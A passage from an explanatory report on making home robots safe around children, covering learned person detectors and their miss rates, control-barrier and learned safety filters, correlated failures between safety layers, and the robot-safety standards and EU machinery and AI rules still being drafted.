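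Bricher and Müller tested one person and one task, with ten repetitions for each method, and describe the result as "not a certified or deployable safety system". They want more work on robustness, fail-safe behaviour, multiple cameras and certification before anyone uses it in production.

### The Fraunhofer procedure

Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe AI systems, have tried to develop a person detector the way engineers develop other safety functions. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describe a robot arm that has to stop for people but may keep working when a driverless vehicle passes. They adapted a five-step cycle from the car industry:

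1. *Requirements.* The arm must be unlikely to hit anyone with force, so the detector must rarely miss people. The team set the target at performance level b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They also listed the conditions in which the system has to work, including how fast people walk and move their arms.
2. *Data.* Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth in a laboratory set up like a production hall. The team kept adding scenes that detectors found difficult.
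3. *Algorithm.* They combined a learned detector with conventional motion detection, which may notice a moving person whom the detector misses.
4. *Evaluation.* They counted missed people instead of relying on the usual average scores, which can hide dangerous errors.
5. *Mitigation.* They looked for the causes of the misses, so that they could change one of the earlier steps and repeat the cycle.

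The detector missed 1,897 (25%) of the 7,532 labelled people in 2,520 test images. The team deliberately chose hard images, including some in which people were completely covered, so the miss rate in everyday use should be lower.

Kurzidem and colleagues then calculated the chance of failure for a system that combines several images in a row and fails only if it misses the person in all of them. With nine images, the chance is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵.

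The 4 × 10⁻⁶ is the chance of missing a person in one group of nine images, but level b limits failures per hour, so the two cannot be compared directly. In the home with 50 encounters a day, and one group of images per encounter, the rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, slightly over the limit. Using eleven images instead of nine would bring it below the limit for level d. A detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test would then qualify for a level that many industrial robots have to meet, which is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the calculation.

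Kurzidem and colleagues state the assumption that each image gives the detector an independent chance to detect a person, then list errors that violate it. Their detector missed someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone hidden behind the box they were carrying. Unusual clothing, such as a fire-protection suit, can also cause it to miss people. In each case, the detector will probably miss the same person in the next image for the same reason.

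The team proposes remedies for each cause, such as more cameras for hidden people and motion detection for unusual poses, but hasn't yet published results with them. They admit that they can't write a complete specification at the start, that much of the work is still manual, and that there is no straightforward way to make an AI-based system safe. If no remedy works, their procedure lets them renegotiate the requirement, which in a factory might mean putting the fence back.

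### When several chances help

The natural reply to these error rates is that a robot takes many images a second. Someone walking towards it appears in dozens of them, and the robot needs to detect that person in only one or two to stop in time.

This is a good argument when the causes of a miss change quickly. *The missing link* (2021), on perception in driverless cars, uses rain as an example. Drops that disturb one measurement are gone by the next, so the errors can count as independent. But if the surface of an oncoming car reflects the sensor's signal badly, the error recurs in every measurement. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a laser scanner keeps missing a distant car, probably because black surfaces absorb the beam.

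A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance of a random miss in one image, n the number of images, and q the share of encounters in which something hides the person from the detector throughout. The chance of missing the person in every image is

P = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The table uses p = ¼, close to the Fraunhofer result.

| Images | If all misses are random (q = 0) | If 1 person in 1,000 stays hidden |
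|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 506 |
| 9 | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 996 |
| 11 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |

More images quickly remove the random errors, but they can't push the total below q. To reach level d in the 50-encounter home, q would have to be below about one in 3 million.

In homes, the causes of missed detections often persist. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding patterns in the errors of vision models, traced failures to detect people mainly to objects or other people blocking the view. In one group of images, the obstacles were blankets, bottles, toys and hands. A toddler playing under a blanket beside the dishwasher could stay hidden for the robot's entire chore.

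In the simulated driving tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on the longest period without a detection than on the overall share of successful detections. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps between detections were short. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which software stops tracking a stationary car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would almost never happen if each had an independent one-in-ten chance, but they are the normal result if the detector doesn't recognise that type of car.

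A home robot can improve its chances of detecting a person by moving, since a view from one side could reveal a child hidden by the dishwasher door. It can also remember what it has seen. After seeing a toddler enter the kitchen, it could keep moving slowly until it has seen her leave, even if it loses sight of her in between. A single detection would then help protect her for the rest of the chore, though the robot would work more slowly.

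Neither helps if there is no time for a second look. Suppose a child runs around a corner 1.5 metres from the arm at 2.5 metres per second. She reaches it in 0.6 seconds, and the arm in the earlier example needs 0.5 seconds to react and stop. That leaves 0.1 seconds, which is enough for one extra image at ten images a second.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

Engineers who want to use a learned detector in a safety function have guidance but few firm rules. The main guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, some safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions.

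The guidance classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which depends on the job the AI does. At level A, the AI runs inside a safety-related system, and at A1 it can make that system's decisions automatically. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

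An AI system's technology class depends on whether engineers know how to check its safety. They can check class I systems with existing safety standards, but class II systems need extra methods. For class III, no set of methods was known that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III.

A learned detector that decides when to stop the robot is at level A1. It drops to level C if a conventional sensor triggers the stop and the detector only helps the robot steer clear of people earlier. Its mistakes then make the conventional stop act more often. This role is much easier to justify, although a class III model is a problem even at level C.

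For class II, the guidance calls for test data on every hazard identified in the risk assessment, varied enough to cover the ways each could arise. Engineers should calculate the test size for a person detector from the target failure rate and the confidence they need, as above. They should also plan for "data drift", when real inputs stop resembling the training data because of a new season, different lighting or a replaced sensor. A measured error rate holds only if the test data are similar enough to real use. A factory can meet that condition by controlling the lighting, the clothing and who comes in, but a robot manufacturer can't control any of these in a customer's home.

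A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. According to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will contain requirements for engineers to use alongside existing safety standards. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. That same month, Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that they considered the specification promising but not yet usable.

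### Certified sensors that don't learn

Some sensors can detect people without training data. ADAR, a sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, sends out ultrasound and times the echoes. An echo from a person 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return, whatever the person is wearing. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, says sound is predictable enough for engineers to calculate the sensor's performance and guarantee a worst-case response time.

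According to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (June 2026), when the sensor detects a person, body part or hazardous object above a minimum size in a protective zone, it makes the machine enter or stay in a safe state. It meets performance level d, with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 760 years. That is 15% of the failure rate that level d allows for the whole stop function, so the other parts, such as the controller, have to fit within the remaining 85%.

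This figure covers faults in the device, not how often a working sensor overlooks someone, so it isn't comparable with a learned detector's miss rate. The relevant limit for a working sensor is the minimum size it can detect, and a toddler's fingers may be smaller.

Ultrasound avoids several problems that defeat cameras. It works in the dark and in glare, and it can detect a crouching person in a strange costume as a large object. A typical laser scanner covers a single plane, but the ultrasound sensor covers 180 degrees both horizontally and vertically, so it could also detect a child lying on the floor.

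The drawback is that the sensor reacts to a chair or a dog as it would to a toddler. This hardly matters while the robot is crossing a room, because it shouldn't run into any of them. But when the robot unloads a dishwasher, the plates, the racks and the open door would all be inside a protective zone around its hands, so it would stop before it touched the first plate. A designer could shrink the zone or switch it off near the hands, but a curious toddler is likely to reach there. The robot would then again need either a detector that can tell a small hand from a plate or an arm that is harmless to touch.

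## Can a separate safety layer make up for a fallible learned controller?

A separate safety layer can catch many of a learned controller's mistakes, but it adds little protection against dangers that neither can detect. In this design, a learned model proposes each action, and a simpler component called a safety filter checks it before it reaches the motors and alters or blocks it if it is unsafe. The model can then be wrong some of the time, as long as the filter has the right rule, current information and enough time to act.

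The design also makes updates easier to manage. The filter works the same way whatever produced the proposed action, so a manufacturer can retrain the model every month without changing the filter. Evidence about the filter would mostly carry over, although a new model might take the robot into situations where nobody has tested the filter.

### How a filter changes an action

An engineer first defines a safe set, which contains all the states the robot is allowed to be in. A function h(x) describes the set, where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. If the robot's hand has to stay at least half a metre from the toddler, then h(x) = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres.

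Checking that h is positive isn't enough, because a fast arm can't stop exactly at the boundary. The filter therefore also limits how quickly h may fall. This is the control-barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the hand is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition provably stays there, as long as its measurements and its model of its own motion are correct.

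Many actions usually meet the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the model's proposal:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² while meeting the condition

In this example, u is the velocity of the hand. Suppose α is 1 per second, the toddler is standing by the cutlery basket, and the model's output would move the hand straight towards her at 1 metre per second.

1. At a distance of 1.1 metres, h is 0.6, so the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 metres per second.
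2. At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2, and the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second.
3. At half a metre, h is zero. The hand can't move any closer, but it can still move sideways or away.

If the model outputs a diagonal movement, the filter reduces only the speed towards the child, so the robot can often carry on working. When the robot is 0.7 metres from her, for example, the filter cuts a speed of 0.8 metres per second towards her to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.6.

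h also falls if the toddler walks towards the robot. If she walks at 0.5 metres per second, then at 0.7 metres the hand has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second to meet the condition. An arm that is already against the worktop can't retreat, so no permitted action is left and the robot needs a fallback. The filter also relies on sensors for her position and speed, so its protection is only as good as their readings.

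### Rules that depend on meaning

Half a metre may be a sensible safety distance for a knife but is excessive for a tea towel. Sinha and colleagues point out that physical safety can be clearly defined mathematically as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, but that it is extremely hard to define a set of states that also captures what objects mean. Researchers have tried to get around this by having an AI model write the rules and a conventional filter enforce them.

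*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes a labelled 3D map of the objects around a robot arm. For each object, the system queries the language model GPT-4o about where it would be unsafe to hold the item in the gripper, whether the arm should approach slowly, and whether it may tilt the item. For example, the arm must keep a cup of water upright and out of the space above a laptop, but it can pass a dry sponge over the laptop and turn it freely. Setting the filter to be cautious changes the barrier condition itself, and in one demonstration this let the arm approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.

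In one set of tests, a person steered the arm by remote control while it held a cup of water near a laptop and some books. Without a filter, the arm was breaking at least one rule 59% of the time. A filter that prevented only collisions reduced this to 42%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

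The zero shows that the filter enforces rules reliably, but not that the rules are right, because the system wrote the semantic rules itself. A separate test compared GPT-4o's rules with more than 50 correct ones. The model found 99% of them when asked about one relationship at a time, and 78% when asked for all at once. Even with the better method, only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. A needless rule is usually less dangerous than a missing one, but too many needless rules could leave a robot with nowhere to put a cup in a crowded kitchen.

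### CORE's 30 trials with a robot dog

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that applies the same idea to a robot moving through a building. CORE is given no map or list of hazards. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, generates rules from the camera view, such as "avoid the area around the wet-floor sign". Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the forbidden area on a grid of the floor. A barrier filter then keeps the robot out of that area.

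In 60 simulated trials, CORE behaved correctly 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a version whose rules were written before the robot saw the building. Simple obstacle avoidance scored 50% because it let every task proceed, safe or unsafe.

Ravichandran and colleagues then ran 30 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. In half of the trials, they sent the robot towards a hazard, such as an area closed off by cones. CORE succeeded in 26 trials. In one of the four failures, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the others, CORE failed to recognise something relevant or marked the wrong area. It never failed to enforce a correctly placed boundary. Four failures are too few to establish a pattern, but enforcement never failed in simulation either.

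Better enforcement would therefore have done little to improve CORE. The vision-language model has more room for improvement. It identified the unsafe areas correctly in 85% of test images and took 4.1 seconds per answer. Newer models are probably more accurate, but the delay matters too, because a toddler walking at 1 metre per second covers about 4 metres in that time. The filter runs much faster, but until the next answer arrives, it enforces rules based on an old view of the room.

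CORE also has a mathematical guarantee, but only that 90% of journeys will avoid unsafe areas. The guarantee depends on the robot detecting a hazard before entering the area around it, which may not happen if the hazard is a child who walks up to the robot. The filter also assumes that standing still is always allowed, which is reasonable for a robot dog near a traffic cone but not for a robot holding a knife beside a toddler.

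### Filters that learn what a spill looks like

Some failures are hard to describe as a distance or a forbidden area. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. The predictions take the form of a compressed internal description of the scene, called a latent state and written z. A classifier assigns each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if sweets have spilled. The filter then estimates

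V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

V is the worst score the robot would reach if it took the best available actions from now on. It turns negative as soon as a spill becomes unavoidable, which may be well before any sweets fall. In a simulated task with toppling blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. If a proposed action would bring V too close to zero, the filter replaces it with the safest action it can find.

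A controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the safety filter, it spilled in 4, and in three of those it lost only one sweet. The filter also let a well-trained controller do its task. It still worked when the Skittles bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M's bag, probably because the world model had not learned how such bags move.

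A latent filter is therefore another fallible learned model, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no formal guarantee. Such a filter also needs examples of failure to learn from. The team recorded 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled, but developers would have to use dummies or simulation for examples of injuries to children.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated pouring task, where an ordinary latent filter overestimated safety and intervened too late. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes making the filter more cautious whenever the world model's recent predictions have been wrong. That should help when the robot is already handling a stiff bag, but less with a sudden danger that isn't preceded by prediction errors.

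### A lamp, a cord and a pitcher

A safety layer can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow an accident if the rule is the wrong one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot recognises both objects, and its filter keeps the arm away from the pitcher. But when the arm lifts the lamp, the cord drags the pitcher to the floor.

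Every action passed the filter's check because h measured only the distance between the arm and the pitcher and did not include the cord. Tsai and colleagues want a robot that can't see where the cord goes to look from another angle or ask its owner before lifting the lamp. To test this, they propose keeping the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and varying only whether the cord is caught.

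Hazards can also outlast the task that created them. In another example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and starts rinsing it, but is interrupted. Later, someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's task record may even list it as cleaned, but there could still be paint inside. They argue that a safety rule should keep applying to the object until the robot has evidence that the danger is gone. The danger is more serious if the owner calls the robot away while a pan is heating, because the hob stays on when the robot switches tasks.

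From these examples they derive two conditions that have to hold throughout an interaction:

- *Protection validity.* The constraint is still the right one, given what is in the room and what has happened so far.
- *Protection viability.* The robot still has a safe response available.

The conditions affect each other. When the robot detects the cord and corrects its constraint, it may find that its planned way of stopping would pull the pitcher over. If it detects the cord too late, there may be no safe movement left. The components can each work as designed and still fail together, for instance because the planner, monitor and controller all rely on the same outdated picture of the table.

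Tsai and colleagues argue that safety needs its own research effort even as robots become more capable, because a robot that reaches the limit of what it can do may fail safely or unsafely. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink, for example, may still be able to put it down away from people. They call this "safe non-completion" and want evaluators to count it separately from both unsafe failures and needless refusals.

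This position paper gives a convincing account of what a safety layer has to do, but it reports no new experiments. The difficulty is knowing when validity has been lost. A robot that treats every hidden cord as a possible hazard would be safe, but it would ask so many questions that its owner might start answering yes without looking.

### Stopping with a hot pan

Viability is hardest to maintain when the robot is holding something dangerous. Suppose it is carrying a pan of boiling water when the toddler comes in. If it stands still, the hot pan stays within reach of a moving child. If it stops abruptly, the water may spill on her. Opening the gripper or cutting the power could be even worse.

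*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents an emergency stop that accounts for the liquid's movement. In one test that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds with a method that ignored the liquid, and the water spilled. When the method accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and spilled nothing. A toddler running at 2.5 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the robot would have to start stopping sooner, and a safety distance measured with an empty pan would be too short for a full one.

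Even after a gentle stop, the robot is still holding the pan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene to argue for two separate checks. A "decision gate" screens the plan, and an "action gate" checks each motor command. The decision gate sets the action gate to keep the pan 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down and takes the pan to a worktop farther away. The decision gate cancels the plan only if the action gate can't maintain that distance. If the decision gate instead applied a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it would reject the plan and freeze the robot in mid-movement.

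That would work well in a large kitchen, but a 1-metre clearance may be impossible in an aisle 1.2 metres wide. The robot would then need a ranked list of fallbacks, such as holding the pan level and as high as it safely can while calling for an adult. It would be better if the robot didn't pick up the pan unless there was somewhere safe to put it down along the way.

The broader argument for separate gates is that each kind of safeguard has gaps that another can fill. If safety training is the only safeguard, nothing stops the model when it errs. A filter on the motors can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore want safeguards that the controller can't bypass and that engineers can test and update separately. This is a good case for using several layers, but calling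 separate gates "necessary" seems too strong for a paper that argues from examples and reports no experiments. Using several layers also doesn't guarantee that they will work together, which is the main concern of Tsai and colleagues.

### When two layers miss the same thing

Kim, Chen and colleagues identify the main limit of their proposal, which is that a safeguard helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the controller's. Two AI models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data, so they may make the same mistakes.

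A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the controller and the filter each miss a danger 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a share s of each layer's failures has a common cause that defeats both at once. With p as the miss rate of each layer, the chance that both miss is approximately

P = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

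| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the combined miss rate is 0.11%, about eleven times what it would be if none did. Most of that 0.11% comes from the common cause, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

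A safety filter that uses the controller's cameras can fail for the same reason as the controller. If the toddler is hidden behind the dishwasher door, neither layer can detect her. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measured a similar blind spot with a pan of wax on a hotplate. A filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan before the wax overheated in 85% of trials, because the colour images contained too little information about temperature. A filter that also had a thermal camera did not fail in any of its 20 trials.

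Sensors and filters can also correct different errors. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a robot had to ignore a target's reflection in a mirror. With only a colour camera and no filter, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. One version with thermal sensing succeeded in 12, and adding a filter that enforced geometric limits raised this to 19.

A safety filter can miss a danger that the camera has captured if it relies on the same internal representation as the planner. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in the way. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's representation had dropped it. They compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's representation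 couldn't distinguish the two scenes in any pair. A filter that processed the same images separately got 86% of the pairs right.

Mootz and colleagues set both filters to let through about 2% of dangerous actions overall. But the filter that shared the planner's representation let through 15% of the dangers caused by the block, compared with 3% for the separate one. A good average can therefore hide a serious weakness to one kind of danger. The shared filter also refused nearly twice as many safe actions, and the planner reached its goal in only 39% of attempts with it, compared with 72% with the separate filter. Separate processing is worthwhile, though it can't recover what the camera didn't capture.

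A door sensor has different weaknesses. A flat battery or a piece of tape can disable it, but a child's posture, clothing or hiding place doesn't affect it. Suppose the toddler walks in on the robot 36 times a year, as in the earlier example, and the controller misses her 1% of the time, or about once every three years. If a filter used the same cameras and shared half of the controller's failures, both would miss her about once every five and a half years. With a door sensor that was equally reliable but shared only 1% of its failures with the controller, that would happen about once every 140 years. These shares are invented, and the sensor wouldn't help if she was already in the kitchen, but the example shows why a cheap switch can add more protection than a second neural network. A certified ultrasonic sensor on the robot would also have different weaknesses from a camera, and it would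 work in rooms without a door.

A force limit is even more independent, because it still works if the cameras and the door sensor both miss her. But it adds nothing if the arm is holding a knife or a hot pan, so designers have to count the layers separately for each hazard. An empty-handed robot could have three layers of protection against hitting the toddler: its cameras, the door sensor and the force limit. The same robot has only its cameras to keep it from putting a plastic tub on a hot hob, unless it also has a heat sensor.

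## What do standards and laws require of a robot sold for the home?

A manufacturer that gives a home robot several layers of protection also has to show that they work. This is much easier for some layers than for others, because most existing requirements concern the robot's body and conventional controls. There doesn't yet appear to be an accepted test of whether a robot would detect a toddler or a hot hob in an unfamiliar house.

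### What home robots can borrow from the cobot rules

No home robot can conform to ISO 10218, the standard that contains the rules for cobots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots, and doesn't cover places open to the public or to non-working adults. Part 1 has the same exclusions and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. In a factory, an engineer completes it by adding a gripper, a task and safeguards, then assesses the result. A home robot arrives complete except for its tasks, which the family supplies.

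A manufacturer can still use the standard's methods in its own risk assessment, such as the formula for separation distance and the procedure for measuring contact forces. Its figures are harder to reuse because they describe working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft for robots outside industry, says that anyone who uses the standard on safety distances has to consider whether its data suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children.

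For some household hazards, there are no equivalent requirements to borrow. Part 2 leaves out the hazards of putting an arm on a mobile platform and of carrying loads such as acids and bases, so it would be of little help with a walking robot carrying a bottle of bleach.

### Standards for service and household robots

The standard that most closely matches a home robot is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of its replacement in July 2025 but does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. Three other standards are at earlier stages of development.

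| Standard | Latest known stage | Does it cover home robots? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | In force | Yes | Personal care robots |
| ISO 13482, revision | Final draft | Yes | The body and controls, with some sensing |
| IEC 63682 | Draft for vote | Yes, indoors | Robots as household appliances |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | No | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 25874 | Working draft | Probably not directly | Requirements common to industrial and service robots |

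The 2024 draft of the ISO 13482 revision can apply to a general-purpose robot, because it covers robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope. It makes the manufacturer and supplier responsible for meeting the requirements, so a family doesn't have to carry out a risk assessment.

Most of that draft concerns the robot's body and controls, including its shape, stability, speed and force. It addresses the room by limiting where the robot may operate and giving an example of a safeguarded space, and it addresses perception by setting requirements for sensing objects and floor surfaces. A foundation-model robot makes autonomous decisions all day, but the clause on autonomous decisions and actions takes up only about a page, compared with about ten pages for wearable robots. Page counts are a crude measure of coverage.

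The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is drafting IEC 63682 in its household appliance series. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) gives its subject as the foreseeable hazards that such robots pose to "all persons" indoors, which would include children. The German objection period ended in July 2026, according to VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). The published scope specifies maximum voltages but no perception test. Appliance standards mostly require tests of the product itself, so this one will probably focus on the robot's body, electrics and controls.

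The IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) provides performance tests but explicitly excludes safety. It covers only robots on wheels or tracks, so it wouldn't apply to NEO.

ISO's draft on balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would address one of the main hazards of a humanoid, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It refers readers to ISO 13482 for household use. *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, from the trade publication Robot Today, points out that ISO 13482 wasn't designed for two-legged walking or AI decision-making. The revision of ISO 13482 should help with walking, since it has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision.

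Makers of home robots could still borrow methods from the balancing standard once it exists. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, so the standard would be published around mid-2028.

ISO 25874 is the least developed of the four drafts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes it as a set of requirements common to industrial and service robots, but excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers. It may therefore affect home robots mainly through future editions of ISO 13482, if they adopt the shared requirements.

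### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that people and robots continually change each other's behaviour, so safety isn't a fixed property of the machine. For example, a toddler might chase a robot because it backs away from her, which a test of the robot alone wouldn't reveal.

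According to Lee, the standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from interaction between a person and a robot. He also objects that the working groups don't systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users. The committee therefore has to decide what counts as a normal way of walking without hearing from many of the people affected.

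Lee argues that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. This is a good objection to restricting where the robot may work, as factories do, but it doesn't rule out cheap measures such as a door sensor.

The 2024 draft partly supports his complaint about missing limits. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable. It does include a step for verifying and validating autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how reliable safety functions have to be, but a manufacturer can verify only the situations it has thought of. The demand for enforcement is better directed at governments, because ISO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

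The committee does not appear to have published a reply. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021), Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard had already identified gaps in the 2014 edition and called for a new standard for robots in public places.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Lawmakers delayed parts of the AI Act in 2026 but kept this date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

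The EU's Machinery Regulation may not apply to a home robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion depends on whether a humanoid that does chores counts as a household appliance, as a dishwasher does. The draft standards support different answers. The ISO 13482 revision has an annex linking it to the regulation, whereas IEC 63682 belongs to the appliance series. There appears to be no official ruling on humanoids.

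The answer matters because the regulation requires stricter assessment of safety systems that learn. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the provisions on autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as a central feature of the regulation. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. The same applies when such a system is built into a machine.

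If a learned detector stops the dishwasher robot's arm when it recognises the toddler, an independent body would probably have to assess that detector. The manufacturer might avoid this assessment by using a conventional ultrasonic sensor to trigger the stop and the learned model only to plan the chore. The regulation therefore allows learned safety functions but gives manufacturers a reason to use simpler ones. Its wording most clearly covers a detector that keeps learning after it is sold, and it is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trained beforehand and then froze.

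The regulation also requires that controls with self-evolving behaviour keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An owner could define a home robot's movement space by marking the rooms it may enter, but a general-purpose robot could not have a complete list of tasks. A manufacturer could define the task as "household chores", but an assessor would struggle to test something so broad.

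### The link with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI safety components in machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe.

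A robot could therefore go on sale in 2027 under general machinery rules, before most of the AI-specific rules exist. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

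Their concern is reasonable, but the gap is smaller than it seems. EUROGIP notes that the basic health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving safety systems to be able to record data about their safety decisions. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to August 2028 for other regulated products, so machinery manufacturers aren't getting a longer delay than the makers of those products.

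The lack of standards may be a bigger problem. Until the new requirements have their own standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. But only one of those had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated by its research service). An independent assessor would have little agreed guidance on how often a robot can fail to detect a toddler and still be considered safe.

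The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even a model that only plans chores can cause a fire if it has the robot put a plastic tub on a hot hob. There is therefore a good argument that a home robot's main model is a safety component, even if a separate system handles emergency stops.

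Other EU laws apply even if the robot counts as an appliance. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, and a revised Product Liability Directive that applies from December 2026. Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent every kind of accident, including semantic accidents, which no standard tests for, but it works mainly by making companies pay after an accident has happened.

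### The United States

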